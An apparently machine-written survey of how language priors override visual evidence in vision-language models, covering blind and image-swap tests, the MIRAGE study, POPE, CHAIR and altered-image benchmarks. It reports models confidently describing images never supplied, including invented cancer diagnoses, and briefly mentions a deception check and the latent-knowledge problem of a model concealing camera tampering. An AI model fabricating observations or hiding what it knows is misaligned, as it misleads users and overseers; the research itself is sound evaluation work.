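# Language priors overriding visual and physical evidence in vision-language and video-language models

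## How a language model is connected to a camera, and what a language prior is

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. A video-language model does the same with a sequence of video frames. People use these models to read documents and charts, describe surroundings to blind users, and comment on what a car's or robot's cameras have recorded.

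A vision-language model's answer can draw on both the picture and the text its language model was trained on. That text makes some answers to a question far more likely than others, even before the model receives a picture. Researchers call this text-based expectation a language prior. Sometimes the prior overrides the picture, and the model describes a green banana in a photograph as yellow, as fluently as it would give a correct description.

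### From pixels to a word

Most current systems join three parts. An encoder turns pixels into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A connector (also called a projector, merger or bridge) converts those vectors into a form the language model can take in. The language model then writes the answer.

Suppose the photograph of the green banana measures 448 by 448 pixels and the question is "What colour is the banana?" *A Modern Multimodal Assistant on a 6 GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes a small model, MiniCPM-V-4.6, layer by layer. The model's encoder cuts the photograph into 1,024 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, arranged in 32 rows of 32, and turns each patch into a vector of 1,152 numbers. The encoder's 27 layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a piece of peel also reflects the stalk and the table around it. Two merging steps, one partway through the encoder and one after it, together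 reduce each block of 4 by 4 patches to a single vector. The second step also gives this vector the same width as the language model's word vectors. The language model receives the resulting 64 vectors, called visual tokens. If a detail of the photograph is missing from these tokens, later steps can only guess it.

The system splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a stored vector for each, and puts the text and visual tokens in one sequence. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token". After that, the model has no separate channel for visual information. Its layers use attention, in which each position takes in a weighted mixture of information from the positions before it. The weights on the visual tokens may be large or close to zero. After the last layer, the model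 assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, built an extreme version of this design. They took GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters and no vision of its own, and attached a 400-million-parameter encoder from another model family. They trained only the connector between them, about 50 million parameters. The whole system computes

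p(answer | image, question) = f(answer | visual tokens, question tokens),

where f is the unchanged language model. Every habit it had picked up from text was in place before the first image arrived, and the training could not alter any of them.

Other designs connect images to the language model differently. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL also adds features from three depths of the vision encoder to the first three layers of the language model, and for video it puts a timestamp in ordinary text before each group of frames. A few systems drop the encoder and feed nearly raw image patches to the language model.

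### What the training rewards

The language model is usually trained on text alone before it is connected to an encoder, and the encoder has often been trained to match images to their captions. For Qwen3-VL, the first stage trained only the connector between them, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, images of known entities and text in images. The next stage trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens, adding question-answer pairs and including some pure text to preserve the model's language ability.

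Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a number called the loss. For question-answer data, Lee and colleagues use the average of −log p(answer | image, question) over the training examples, counting only the answer tokens. The loss is small when the model gives the recorded answer a high probability, regardless of how it arrived at that probability.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 of every 100 training photographs of bananas are paired with the answer "yellow" and 5 with "green". A model that splits its probability evenly between the two colours has an average loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If it learns to put 95% on "yellow" whenever the question contains the word "banana", the loss falls to about 0.20. Perfect vision could remove only that remaining 0.20, three quarters of which comes from the five green bananas. Most of the possible reduction in loss therefore requires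 no use of the image, and the language model had probably already learned from text to associate bananas with yellow.

Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VisNec*, measured this effect example by example. They computed the loss on each training answer with the image and again with the image tokens masked out, then scored the example by the difference. A request to describe regions of a picture given only by coordinates scored 3.47, because text alone doesn't help there. A question about whether a cow's horn was large or small scored 0.21. A question about where the happy woman was, in a picture with no woman, scored −1.21 because the image made the recorded answer harder to predict. Their method selected 15% of a standard 665,000-example collection, and training on that subset gave 100.2% of the full collection's average performance. This is good evidence that much of the usual material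 is dispensable, but weaker evidence that the selected examples teach a model to use the image, because text alone can also answer part of many benchmarks.

Developers have known about the problem for a while. *Data Efficient Masked Language Modeling for Vision and Language* (2021) studied an older training method, in which a model fills in hidden words in a caption, and found that the hidden words were often stop words or punctuation, which a model can fill in with little help from the image. *Data Metabolism* (2025) describes a filter that runs three language models on the training questions without the images. The developers convert 70% of the examples that these models repeatedly answer correctly into text-only data, so that the model they are training does not learn to ignore images.

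Systems without a visual encoder show the same incentive more clearly. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out that when the loss covers only text tokens, visual tokens receive a learning signal only when text positions attend to them. Early in training, the image patches are uninformative and receive little attention. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of attention on visual tokens at the twelfth layer rose from 0.217 to 0.645 after a sudden drop in the loss. They hypothesize that the patches received little attention until they had become useful enough to attract it, which is consistent with the calculation in the banana example.

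### The prior, the grounded answer and Bayes' rule

The language prior is p(answer | question), the probability a model gives an answer based on its training and the wording of the question, without the image. *Residual Decoding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. When the model also has the image, the probability is p(answer | image, question), and the answer is grounded if it changes when the relevant part of the image changes. For example, "yellow" is correct for a yellow banana but ungrounded if the model would also have answered "yellow" for a green one.

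Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities. For two rival answers it is easiest to read as odds:

p(green | image, question) / p(yellow | image, question) = [p(green | question) / p(yellow | question)] × [p(image | green, question) / p(image | yellow, question)]

The left side is the odds of green against yellow given both the image and the wording. On the right, the first factor is the odds from the wording alone, and the last is how many times likelier the image is if the banana is green than if it is yellow. With the invented figures from above, the wording gives odds of 1 to 19 for green. In sharp daylight the last factor might be 200, which makes the odds 200 to 19 and the probability of green 91%. Under an orange kitchen lamp it might be only 4, which makes the odds 4 to 19 and the probability 17%, so the model answers "yellow" even though the image favors green. If the factor is 1,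 the image has no effect on the odds. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) derives this case formally, showing that p(answer | image, question) reduces to p(answer | question) when the visual features carry no information about the answer beyond what the question gives.

This rule describes how a network's probabilities should fit together, not the steps the network computes. It also shows that relying on a prior is not in itself a mistake. A person with the same poor glimpse under the lamp should bet on yellow too. Relying on a prior becomes a problem when the prior doesn't fit the setting (most bananas in a ripening warehouse are green), when the model treats a clear image as a poor one, or when it answers only "yellow" and leaves out the 17% chance that the banana is not yellow.

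The usual way to measure a language prior is to withhold the image and record the model's answer. But a model trained on images may behave oddly without one, and Dong and colleagues concede that input without an image lies outside its training distribution. *Residual Decoding* gives an alternative that averages the model's answers over many images that could plausibly accompany the question.

Comparing a model's accuracy with and without images gives a rough idea of the scale of the language prior. On MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of college-level subjects with images, random guessing scores 12.2%. Lee and colleagues' adapted GLM-5.2 scored 42.3% without the images and 56.8% with them. In Accounting, on the related test MMMU, the image raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%, because the numbers were in the image and not in the question. In Art, the model scored 63.3% without the image and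 56.7% with it, but each subject has so few questions that this gap may well be noise. Some of the correct answers given without the image come from real knowledge and some from guessing. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) criticizes plain accuracy scores for mixing both with answers that come from seeing the image.

### Four failures that can look alike

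Misperception is a failure to register correctly what an image shows. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) describe a model that was shown a photograph of Mukden Palace in Shenyang and placed it in Beijing. When asked whether the building was Mukden Palace, the model replied that it was the Forbidden City. Vo and colleagues ask about the true name and three false ones, and count an object as recognised only if the model accepts the true name and rejects the others. This separates misperception from errors that follow correct recognition. In another example, a model correctly identified a pale tussock moth, a species of Europe and Asia, but said it lived on the East Coast of North America.

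A hallucination is a statement about an image or video that the content does not support. For example, a model might report a bowl of apples next to a banana when the banana is the only thing on the table. The term describes only the output, which either misperception or a strong prior can cause.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "mirage" for a model's confident description of an image that nobody supplied, for instance after a failed upload.

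Expectation can also override correct perception, so that a model answers "yellow" even though its internal vectors encode "green". Distinguishing this from misperception requires either a second question or a measurement inside the model, because the answer is the same in both cases.

Models often report what a picture shows even when it contradicts their language prior. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. When asked what colour the object was "here", the models gave the colour in the picture about 90% of the time. When asked what colour a strawberry is "usually", they gave the normal colour in only 18% to 56% of cases, and otherwise mostly gave the colour in the picture. These were small models (3 to 10 billion parameters), and the colour changes were large and easy to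 see. The prior may override the visual evidence when that evidence is only a few pixels or half a second of video.

### Accurate reports and faithful reports

A report is accurate if it matches the world and faithful if it matches what the system's internal representation encodes. If the kitchen lamp leads the encoder to represent the green banana as yellow, the answer "yellow" is faithful but inaccurate. If the banana is yellow but the encoder represents it as green, and the language model writes "yellow" because of its language prior, the answer is accurate but unfaithful. An accuracy test counts that answer as correct, even though the same prior will produce an error on the next green banana.

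In research on language models, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) draws a closely parallel distinction between accuracy, whether a model's beliefs match the truth, and honesty, whether its statements match its beliefs. An earlier version involving cameras comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. It describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will record and whose internal state includes the fact that someone has tampered with them. The predicted footage looks fine, and the problem is to train the model to report the tampering anyway. Ordinary systems already show a similar gap between the information they contain and the answers they give. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) could read the speed of a clip from a video encoder's features when the attached language model answered at chance.

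Faithfulness is harder to measure than accuracy because it requires deciding what a representation encodes. The common tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model's later layers use it.

### How visual question answering ran into the problem

Researchers encountered language priors well before today's systems. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the task of answering free-form questions about images and released about 250,000 images with some 760,000 questions. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, then examined how often guesses made without the image were correct on that dataset. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "yes" was right for 87% of those that began "Do you see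 a". People had written the questions while looking at the images, so they rarely asked about an object such as a clock tower unless the image showed one.

To fix this, the dataset needed more varied answers to each question, meaning a more even p(answer | question). If "yes" and "no" were only equally common overall, a model could still guess the answer from a question's opening words. Goyal and colleagues therefore showed crowd workers an image, a question and its answer, along with 24 similar images, and asked them to pick one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, was published in 2017 and has about 1.1 million image-question pairs. The model that won the 2016 challenge, trained on the old data, scored 60.4% on the old questions and 54.2% on the balanced ones.

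Retraining on the full balanced set brought the winner's accuracy back up to 59.1%. A model given only the question and retrained the same way still scored 43.0%. Balancing had weakened the prior without removing it, partly because the workers found no suitable second image for 22% of the questions. Often the object was too small in the original picture, or photographs showing a different answer were too rare. Goyal and colleagues give "What color is the banana?" as an example of the second problem.

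## How tests separate looking from guessing

In a blind test, researchers remove or black out the visual input, leave the questions unchanged, and count how many answers are still right. Goyal and colleagues ran an early blind test by training a model on the questions alone. Other tests change the image instead of removing it, so that a model using the image has to change its answer.

### Removing, blacking out and blurring the image

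Replacing the image with a black one keeps visual tokens in their usual place in the input. Tests of driving models also use black frames. A black image is still an image, though, and a model can truthfully describe it as black. Sending the question with no image avoids that problem, but gives the model a kind of input that was rare in its training.

*Seeing without Looking* (2026) compares removing the whole image with blacking out part of it, using 300 yes-or-no questions. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, answered 94% correctly with the whole image, 88% with half of it black and 78% with three quarters black. With no image it answered "no" every time, which was right for half of the questions. A model that ignored images could not have dropped from 94% to 50% when they were removed, so LLaVA was using them. The 78% is harder to interpret, because the visible quarter may have held enough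 evidence to answer or may only have improved the model's guesses.

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred the images of twelve benchmarks step by step. A substantial share of three models' answers stayed the same at every level of blur and still counted as correct. Blurring removes fine detail before the general layout, so some of those questions may need only the layout (a beach is recognisable through heavy blur). If the question is about a small detail, though, an answer that never changes probably did not come from seeing that detail.

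### Swapping the image or altering one detail

A model that can detect a missing image may still fail to detect a wrong one. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) paired each of 1,000 questions with a black image, a wrong image from the same domain (such as another patient's chest X-ray) and an image from an unrelated domain. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, answered as if the image supported the question in 74% of cases with the black image, 38% with the same-domain image and 24% with the unrelated one. The scoring explains part of the difference, because a response that described what a wrong image really showed did not count as a failure, and a black image has nothing to describe.

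The swap is more informative when the new image calls for the opposite answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One system answered "yes" whatever the image. Another changed its answers, but not in line with the correct ones. Four systems did use the image, but after the swap they still gave about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. Some of these apparent mistakes may come from errors in the answer key, which was based on radiologists' written reports, but such errors are unlikely to explain them all.

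Replacing an X-ray with another one also changes the patient, the exposure and the position of the body. Editing only the detail that determines the correct answer, as Lietzow and colleagues did when they recoloured a strawberry, keeps everything else constant. If the model's answer changes to match the edit, the edited detail caused the change. However, an edited picture may look unnatural, and a model may react to traces of the editing.

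### Why matched pairs are stricter than single items

A matched pair is two inputs with the same question and mostly the same content but different correct answers. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gets both answers right. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of photographs and asks what colour the banana is in each photograph. In every pair, one banana is yellow and the other is green. A model that always answers "yellow" is right on 100 of the 200 photographs but gets no pairs right.

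| How the model answers | Single items right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the expected answer | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each item | 50% | 25% |
| Uses the image in 60% of pairs, otherwise gives the expected answer | 80% | 60% |
| Uses the image in 60% of pairs, otherwise tosses a coin | 80% | 70% |
| Always uses the image correctly | 100% | 100% |

If a model gets a share *a* of the single items right, its pair accuracy lies between 2*a* − 1 and *a*. The lower limit applies when every wrong answer falls in a different pair, and the upper limit when the model gets both items wrong in every pair it fails. A model that falls back on one fixed answer gets exactly one item wrong in each pair it fails, so its pair accuracy is at the lower limit.

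Pairs also make the blind score predictable. Without the images, the two halves of a pair are the same input, so a model that doesn't answer at random gives the same answer to both and gets exactly one right. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Correct Answers* on 48 pairs of photographs in which a claim such as "the cup is left of the bowl" was true of one photograph and false of the other. Blind accuracy was exactly 50% on single items and zero on pairs. With the images, a Qwen3 model got 82% of single items right and LLaVA got 54%, barely above the blind score. LLaVA's 94% on the yes-or-no questions above is therefore a poor guide to whether it uses the image to judge left and right.

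Ma and colleagues also reversed the design by giving the model two opposing claims about one image. Two "yes" answers show a tendency to agree, and two "no" answers show a tendency to reject. If the model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, the answers suggest that it detected a difference but got it backwards.

When a model fails an image pair, the result doesn't show whether it misperceived an image or a prior overrode what it perceived correctly. A pass can also mislead, because if most of the green bananas in a test hang on trees and most of the yellow ones lie in fruit bowls, a model can guess the color from the setting. Pairs of videos that begin alike and end differently can test physical events in the same way.

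### MIRAGE: describing images that nobody supplied

The best-known blind tests of recent frontier models come from Asadi and colleagues at Stanford, who coined the term "mirage". Their Phantom-0 test has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?" They sent each question with no image and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 then flagged every response that mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses it did not flag.

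The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60%. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas number plate reading BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The rate depends heavily on the prompt's wording. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The companies' chat applications detected the missing image more often than the same models did through the programming interface, but this advantage disappeared when the message stated that it had one attachment. Other set-ups give lower rates. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes Carnegie Mellon research in which Claude, GPT-5 and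 Gemini invented a diagnosis in 18% of medical cases presented without their images, partly based on assumptions about the patient's demographic group.

The automatic judge adds some uncertainty. Ahmed and colleagues compared the same kind of judge, which reads only the response, with human labels on 420 responses. It flagged 96% of the mirages, but people agreed with only about half of the flags. Their test included wrong images, which such a judge cannot detect, so the overcount on Phantom-0 is probably smaller.

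#### Why invented medical images lean towards disease

Asadi and colleagues told Gemini-3-Pro that a message had an image attached when it had none, and asked for a description and a final diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: skin moles, heart tracings, brain scans, chest X-rays and pathology slides. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but the diseases together outnumbered it. The most common diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis.

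Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation. Training data contain no missing images, so nothing in training determines what a model should do when one is absent. Suppose that it behaves as if it averaged over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question),

where the sum runs over possible images. Medical pictures tend to enter a training collection because they show something noteworthy, so the images with the most weight in this sum are images of disease. This fits the results, but the averaging is an assumption that nobody has measured inside a model. The experiment also covered a single model, and a request for a "final diagnosis" invites a disease. GPT-5, when asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, reported clear lungs.

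### The mirage score and the text-only radiologist

Asadi and colleagues also ran ordinary benchmarks without their images. They define the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each averaged between 70% and 80% across six benchmarks, two of them for video. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top.

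They state that in every combination of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy the images added. Some of their own counts for Gemini-3-Pro, one of the strongest models tested, contradict this. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, it answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without images and 69% with them, so the images added 37 points. On the medical test MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 38% without images and 78% with them, a gain of 40 points. The general finding that text alone accounts for a large part of the scores still holds.

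Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test on chest X-rays, with the images removed. On a held-out part of the test, it outperformed every frontier model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described findings in X-rays it had never received. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test before this training.

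This is strong evidence that the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options gives many answers away. It is much weaker evidence about how radiologists compare with models, because the radiologists had not learned which kind of option tends to be right by studying 100,000 questions from the same source.

#### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark designers often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried when prompted this way than when given the same questions with no image and no mention that it was missing. On MMMU-Pro, which tests college-level subjects, the model did better without the notice in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in 5. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering as though it had an image uses patterns in the questions that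 it does not use when told to guess.

The data don't fully support that interpretation. The added instruction also asked for reasons and may have changed the answers in other ways, and the comparison covered only one model. It is safer to conclude that a filter that relies on explicit guessing will let through some questions that models can answer blind.

#### What the B-Clean filter removes

Asadi and colleagues propose fixing benchmarks with a filter called B-Clean. Every model being compared first answers the questions without images, and B-Clean removes any question that at least one model got right. The models then answer the remaining questions with images. With three models, B-Clean removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro.

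Much of this could be luck. If three models chose at random among five options, at least one would answer correctly on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), and B-Clean would delete all of those, however well designed they were. The remaining questions are also a skewed sample, since they include many whose wording points to a wrong answer. This may be why GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. If so, the wording still misled GPT-5.1 when it had the image.

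The order of the models changed on two of the three cleaned benchmarks. In both cases GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places, but the final gap between them was one or two points on about 500 questions, which is too small to show which model is better. Asadi and colleagues recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the filtering, and say it may miss some guessable questions.

### What a high blind score proves

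Two models could both score 70% on a benchmark without images and 90% with them, and so have identical mirage scores, even if one uses the image for every question and the other uses it only when it can't answer from the text. A high score without images therefore proves that the questions are guessable, but not that the model ignores images when it has them. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say they do not claim that models never use images.

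Results from other tests support the objection. Ahmed and colleagues found that images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points depending on the domain, which suggests that a model's score without images depends on the questions at least as much as on the model. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports that without images, Gemma-3, an open model from Google, kept about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary free-form questions but scored zero on a task designed to require the image.

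The mirage score also gives credit for chance. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 60% with images and 50% without has a mirage score of 83%, although its blind answers are no better than a coin toss. *Same Reward, Different Skills* subtracts the chance level *c* from both accuracies:

corrected score = (accuracy without images − *c*) / (accuracy with images − *c*).

One small model had almost the same uncorrected scores on the benchmarks BLINK and MathVerse, 83% and 85%, but its corrected scores were 27% and 66%. The correction also lowers GPT-5.1's blind result on the four-option version of MMMU-Pro from 63% of its normal accuracy to 45%, which is still a large share. It matters most for tests with few options, such as VQA-RAD, a medical benchmark that had only yes-or-no questions in the MIRAGE study.

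This objection doesn't show that the models use the images, however. As the banana example showed, training gives them little reason to look when text is enough. Ahmed and colleagues prove the general result that the best possible model that ignores images has a higher average loss than the best model that uses them, by exactly I(answer; image | question), the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. When Lotfinia and colleagues changed the X-rays, half of the answers stayed the same even in systems that demonstrably used the image. Swaps and matched pairs are the right tests of whether a model looks, while a blind test is best at showing which benchmarks can't settle that question.

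### Blind tests of newer models

One of OpenAI's checks for deception removes the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and counts how often the model answers anyway. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the rate rose from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 to 88.8% for GPT-5.2 when the prompt required a strict format, such as a single integer. It also rose with a more lenient format, from 34.1% to 54%, so the strict format doesn't explain the whole increase. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to GPT-5.2 prioritizing the format instruction over admitting that it had no image.

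Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, gave 28 models, including the late-2026 models Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 1,116 questions about laboratory data, with and without the images. Across all models, 11,102 of 31,248 answers (36%) were correct with images and 6,570 (21%) without. The pooled mirage score, the number correct without images as a share of the number correct with them, was 59%, even though the benchmark's developers had already removed or rewritten questions that a model could answer from the text.

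When models received no images, only 9.2% of their responses acknowledged that evidence was missing. The prompt asked for an answer and did not offer the option of abstaining, so this figure can't be compared with the Phantom-0 rates. The totals also combine models whose normal accuracy ranged from 16% to 55%, and the strongest may behave differently from the average. Still, the problem clearly persisted in models later than those of 2025.

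### Two kinds of mirage

When asked about an X-ray that wasn't provided, a model might infer the likeliest answer from the question's wording, or form something like an internal picture of an X-ray and describe that. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) call these textual biases and spurious images. They looked for signs of both inside two open models, with 2 billion and 32 billion parameters.

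To find examples of mirage-like behaviour with the image present, which can't be identified directly from a model's output, researchers compared each model's responses with and without the image. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response with the image mirage-like. If the model without the image said that it could not answer, they labelled its response with the image non-mirage. They also had another model paraphrase each question four times and kept pairs in which the image and meaning stayed the same but the label changed. Then they trained linear probes to predict the label from the models' internal vectors.

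On VQA-RAD, probes on the residual stream were right 75% of the time for the smaller model and 72% for the larger. A classifier given only the response text was right 62% and 59% of the time. On MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, the probes' accuracy fell to between 57% and 68%. Ben-Levi and colleagues think this is because those two tests mix both kinds of mirage, whereas VQA-RAD produces mostly spurious images. A separate model judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like responses needed the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA.

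They also measured how much the wording helps, with what they call the Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?").

For the smaller model, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question typically multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 3.3. On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, so the question typically made the correct answer less likely. A model that still describes an X-ray on VQA-RAD is therefore not simply inferring the answer from the question's wording.

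The evidence for two mechanisms is suggestive at best. Under the theory, probes should improve when trained separately on questions that do and do not seem to need the image, but Ben-Levi and colleagues found no improvement. The labels are also doubtful, because an answer counts as mirage-like if it is the same with and without the image, even when the model used the image to reach it. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the division a hypothesis and say that testing it will require changing the model's internal vectors and observing the effect on its answer. If they are right, removing guessable questions from the training data would reduce textual biases but have little effect on spurious images.

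## Still images: absent objects and altered familiar ones

Language priors also cause errors when the image is present. A model may name an object that usually appears in a scene like the one shown but is missing from the image, such as a fork beside a plate of food. It may also describe an altered version of a familiar thing as if it were the normal one, for example by reporting four legs on a dog shown with five.

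### Objects that belong in the scene but are not there

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two versions:

CHAIRi = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

A program finds the objects in each caption. It recognises 80 kinds of object from COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs, along with synonyms such as "player" for "person". It then looks for each object in the photograph's labels and in captions people wrote for the same photograph. Both sources are necessary because people leave objects out of captions, and the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables.

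The captioning systems of 2018 mentioned an absent object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions. To look for the cause, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. One system captioned a picture without a fork "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". The image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only model's top prediction for the last word was "fork". Systems that hallucinated more tended to make errors that the text-only model would also have made.

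CHAIR scores depend heavily on the prompt. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA to "generate a short caption" and then to "provide a brief description". With the second prompt, the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and the captions were about 40% longer. CHAIR also doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can score well by mentioning very little.

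Li and colleagues proposed replacing captions with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), has six questions for each of 500 photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the whole collection ("popular"), or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph ("adversarial"). For a picture of a laid table without a fork, an adversarial question might be about a fork.

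InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested, answered 89% of questions correctly in the random version, 81% in the popular version and 74% in the adversarial version. In all three, it said "yes" to about 94% of the objects that were present, so nearly all of the decline came from absent objects. It wrongly said "yes" to about 16% of absent objects in the random version, 31% in the popular version and 45% in the adversarial version, as calculated from the published figures.

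LLaVA said "yes" to at least 95% of questions and was right on 51% to 54%. Its main reported score, F1, was higher, at 67% to 69%. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects for which the model says "yes". When half of the objects are present, a model that always says "yes" gets 50% on the first measure and 100% on the second, for an F1 of 67%.

All these scores are for models that developers replaced long ago, but researchers still use POPE. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) tests a hallucination detector on POPE and on a similar set with three absent objects for every present one. A model that always answers "no" would score 75% on the second set.

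Neither CHAIR nor POPE isolates the language prior. A vision encoder trained on millions of photographs can also learn that forks often appear with plates, and may then represent a shiny napkin ring as a fork. POPE's adversarial questions show that learned associations affect the model's answers, but not whether the model learned them from text or from images.

### Familiar things with one detail changed

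Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered one detail of well-known things and asked models neutrally worded questions about the altered versions. An image generator added a leg to pictures of 91 animals, and people discarded any picture in which the extra leg wasn't clear. Other images showed a sports shoe with a fourth stripe in its three-stripe logo, a flag missing a star, a chessboard missing a piece, or a Sudoku grid with an extra row. The set also included altered optical illusions and patterned grids in which one cell broke the pattern. It contained 1,392 images, counting copies at three sizes.

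The five models they tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five identified the unaltered subjects and gave the usual counts without a single mistake. On the altered images, their average results were much worse:

| Task | Correct | Expected but wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2% | 94% |
| Logos | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | 26% | 68% |
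| Rows and columns of game boards | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | 51% | 49% |
| Patterned grids | 22% | 43% |

The models averaged 17% accuracy across the seven tasks. The illusion task raises this average because its questions are yes-or-no, so random guessing would score 50%, and because half of its images were unaltered. The average for the other six tasks is 11%.

Asking a direct question did not help much. When asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" or its equivalent for the other subjects, the models were right about every original but only 25% of the altered versions, well below chance. In a test with 78 human participants, those who saw each altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time, and those who saw it for a fifth of a second did so 50% of the time.

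It is tempting to conclude that the models can count and that their priors overrule the count. But the perfect scores on unaltered images don't show that they can count, because the textbook answer is correct there. A model with weak eyesight that always fell back on what it knew would produce the same results. Weak eyesight does explain part of the failure, since models did badly on the patterned grids too, where there was no textbook answer to remember. (Many of the wrong answers matched the surrounding cells, so these errors may involve a different kind of expectation.)

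Other results also point to the prior. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered the average score from 17% to 13%, although the altered object looked the same. Moondream, a model with only 2 billion parameters that marks the position of each thing it counts, got 74% of the leg counts right, so even a small model could detect the extra legs. Vo and colleagues also tested a small LLaVA model on telling four from five. It was right 66% of the time with plain rectangles but only 50% with animals, and it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged ones, even though a linear probe on its encoder's output could tell the two apart in 95% of cases.

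Removing the background raised the five models' average from 17% to 38%. This result is harder to interpret because cropping removes some clues to what the object is but also makes the altered part easier to see.

GPT-5, tested later, scored 31% overall. It counted chess pieces correctly 85% of the time but was right on only 5% of the animals.

### Ruling out weak eyesight and missing knowledge

*HallusionBench* (2023) was an early attempt to separate these causes. It has 1,129 questions about 346 figures, including charts, maps, posters and famous illusions. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, describes two types of question in HallusionBench: vision-dependent questions, which can't be answered without the figure, and vision-supplement questions, which can be answered from general knowledge that the figure may confirm or contradict. Many of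 the figures come in an original and an edited version.

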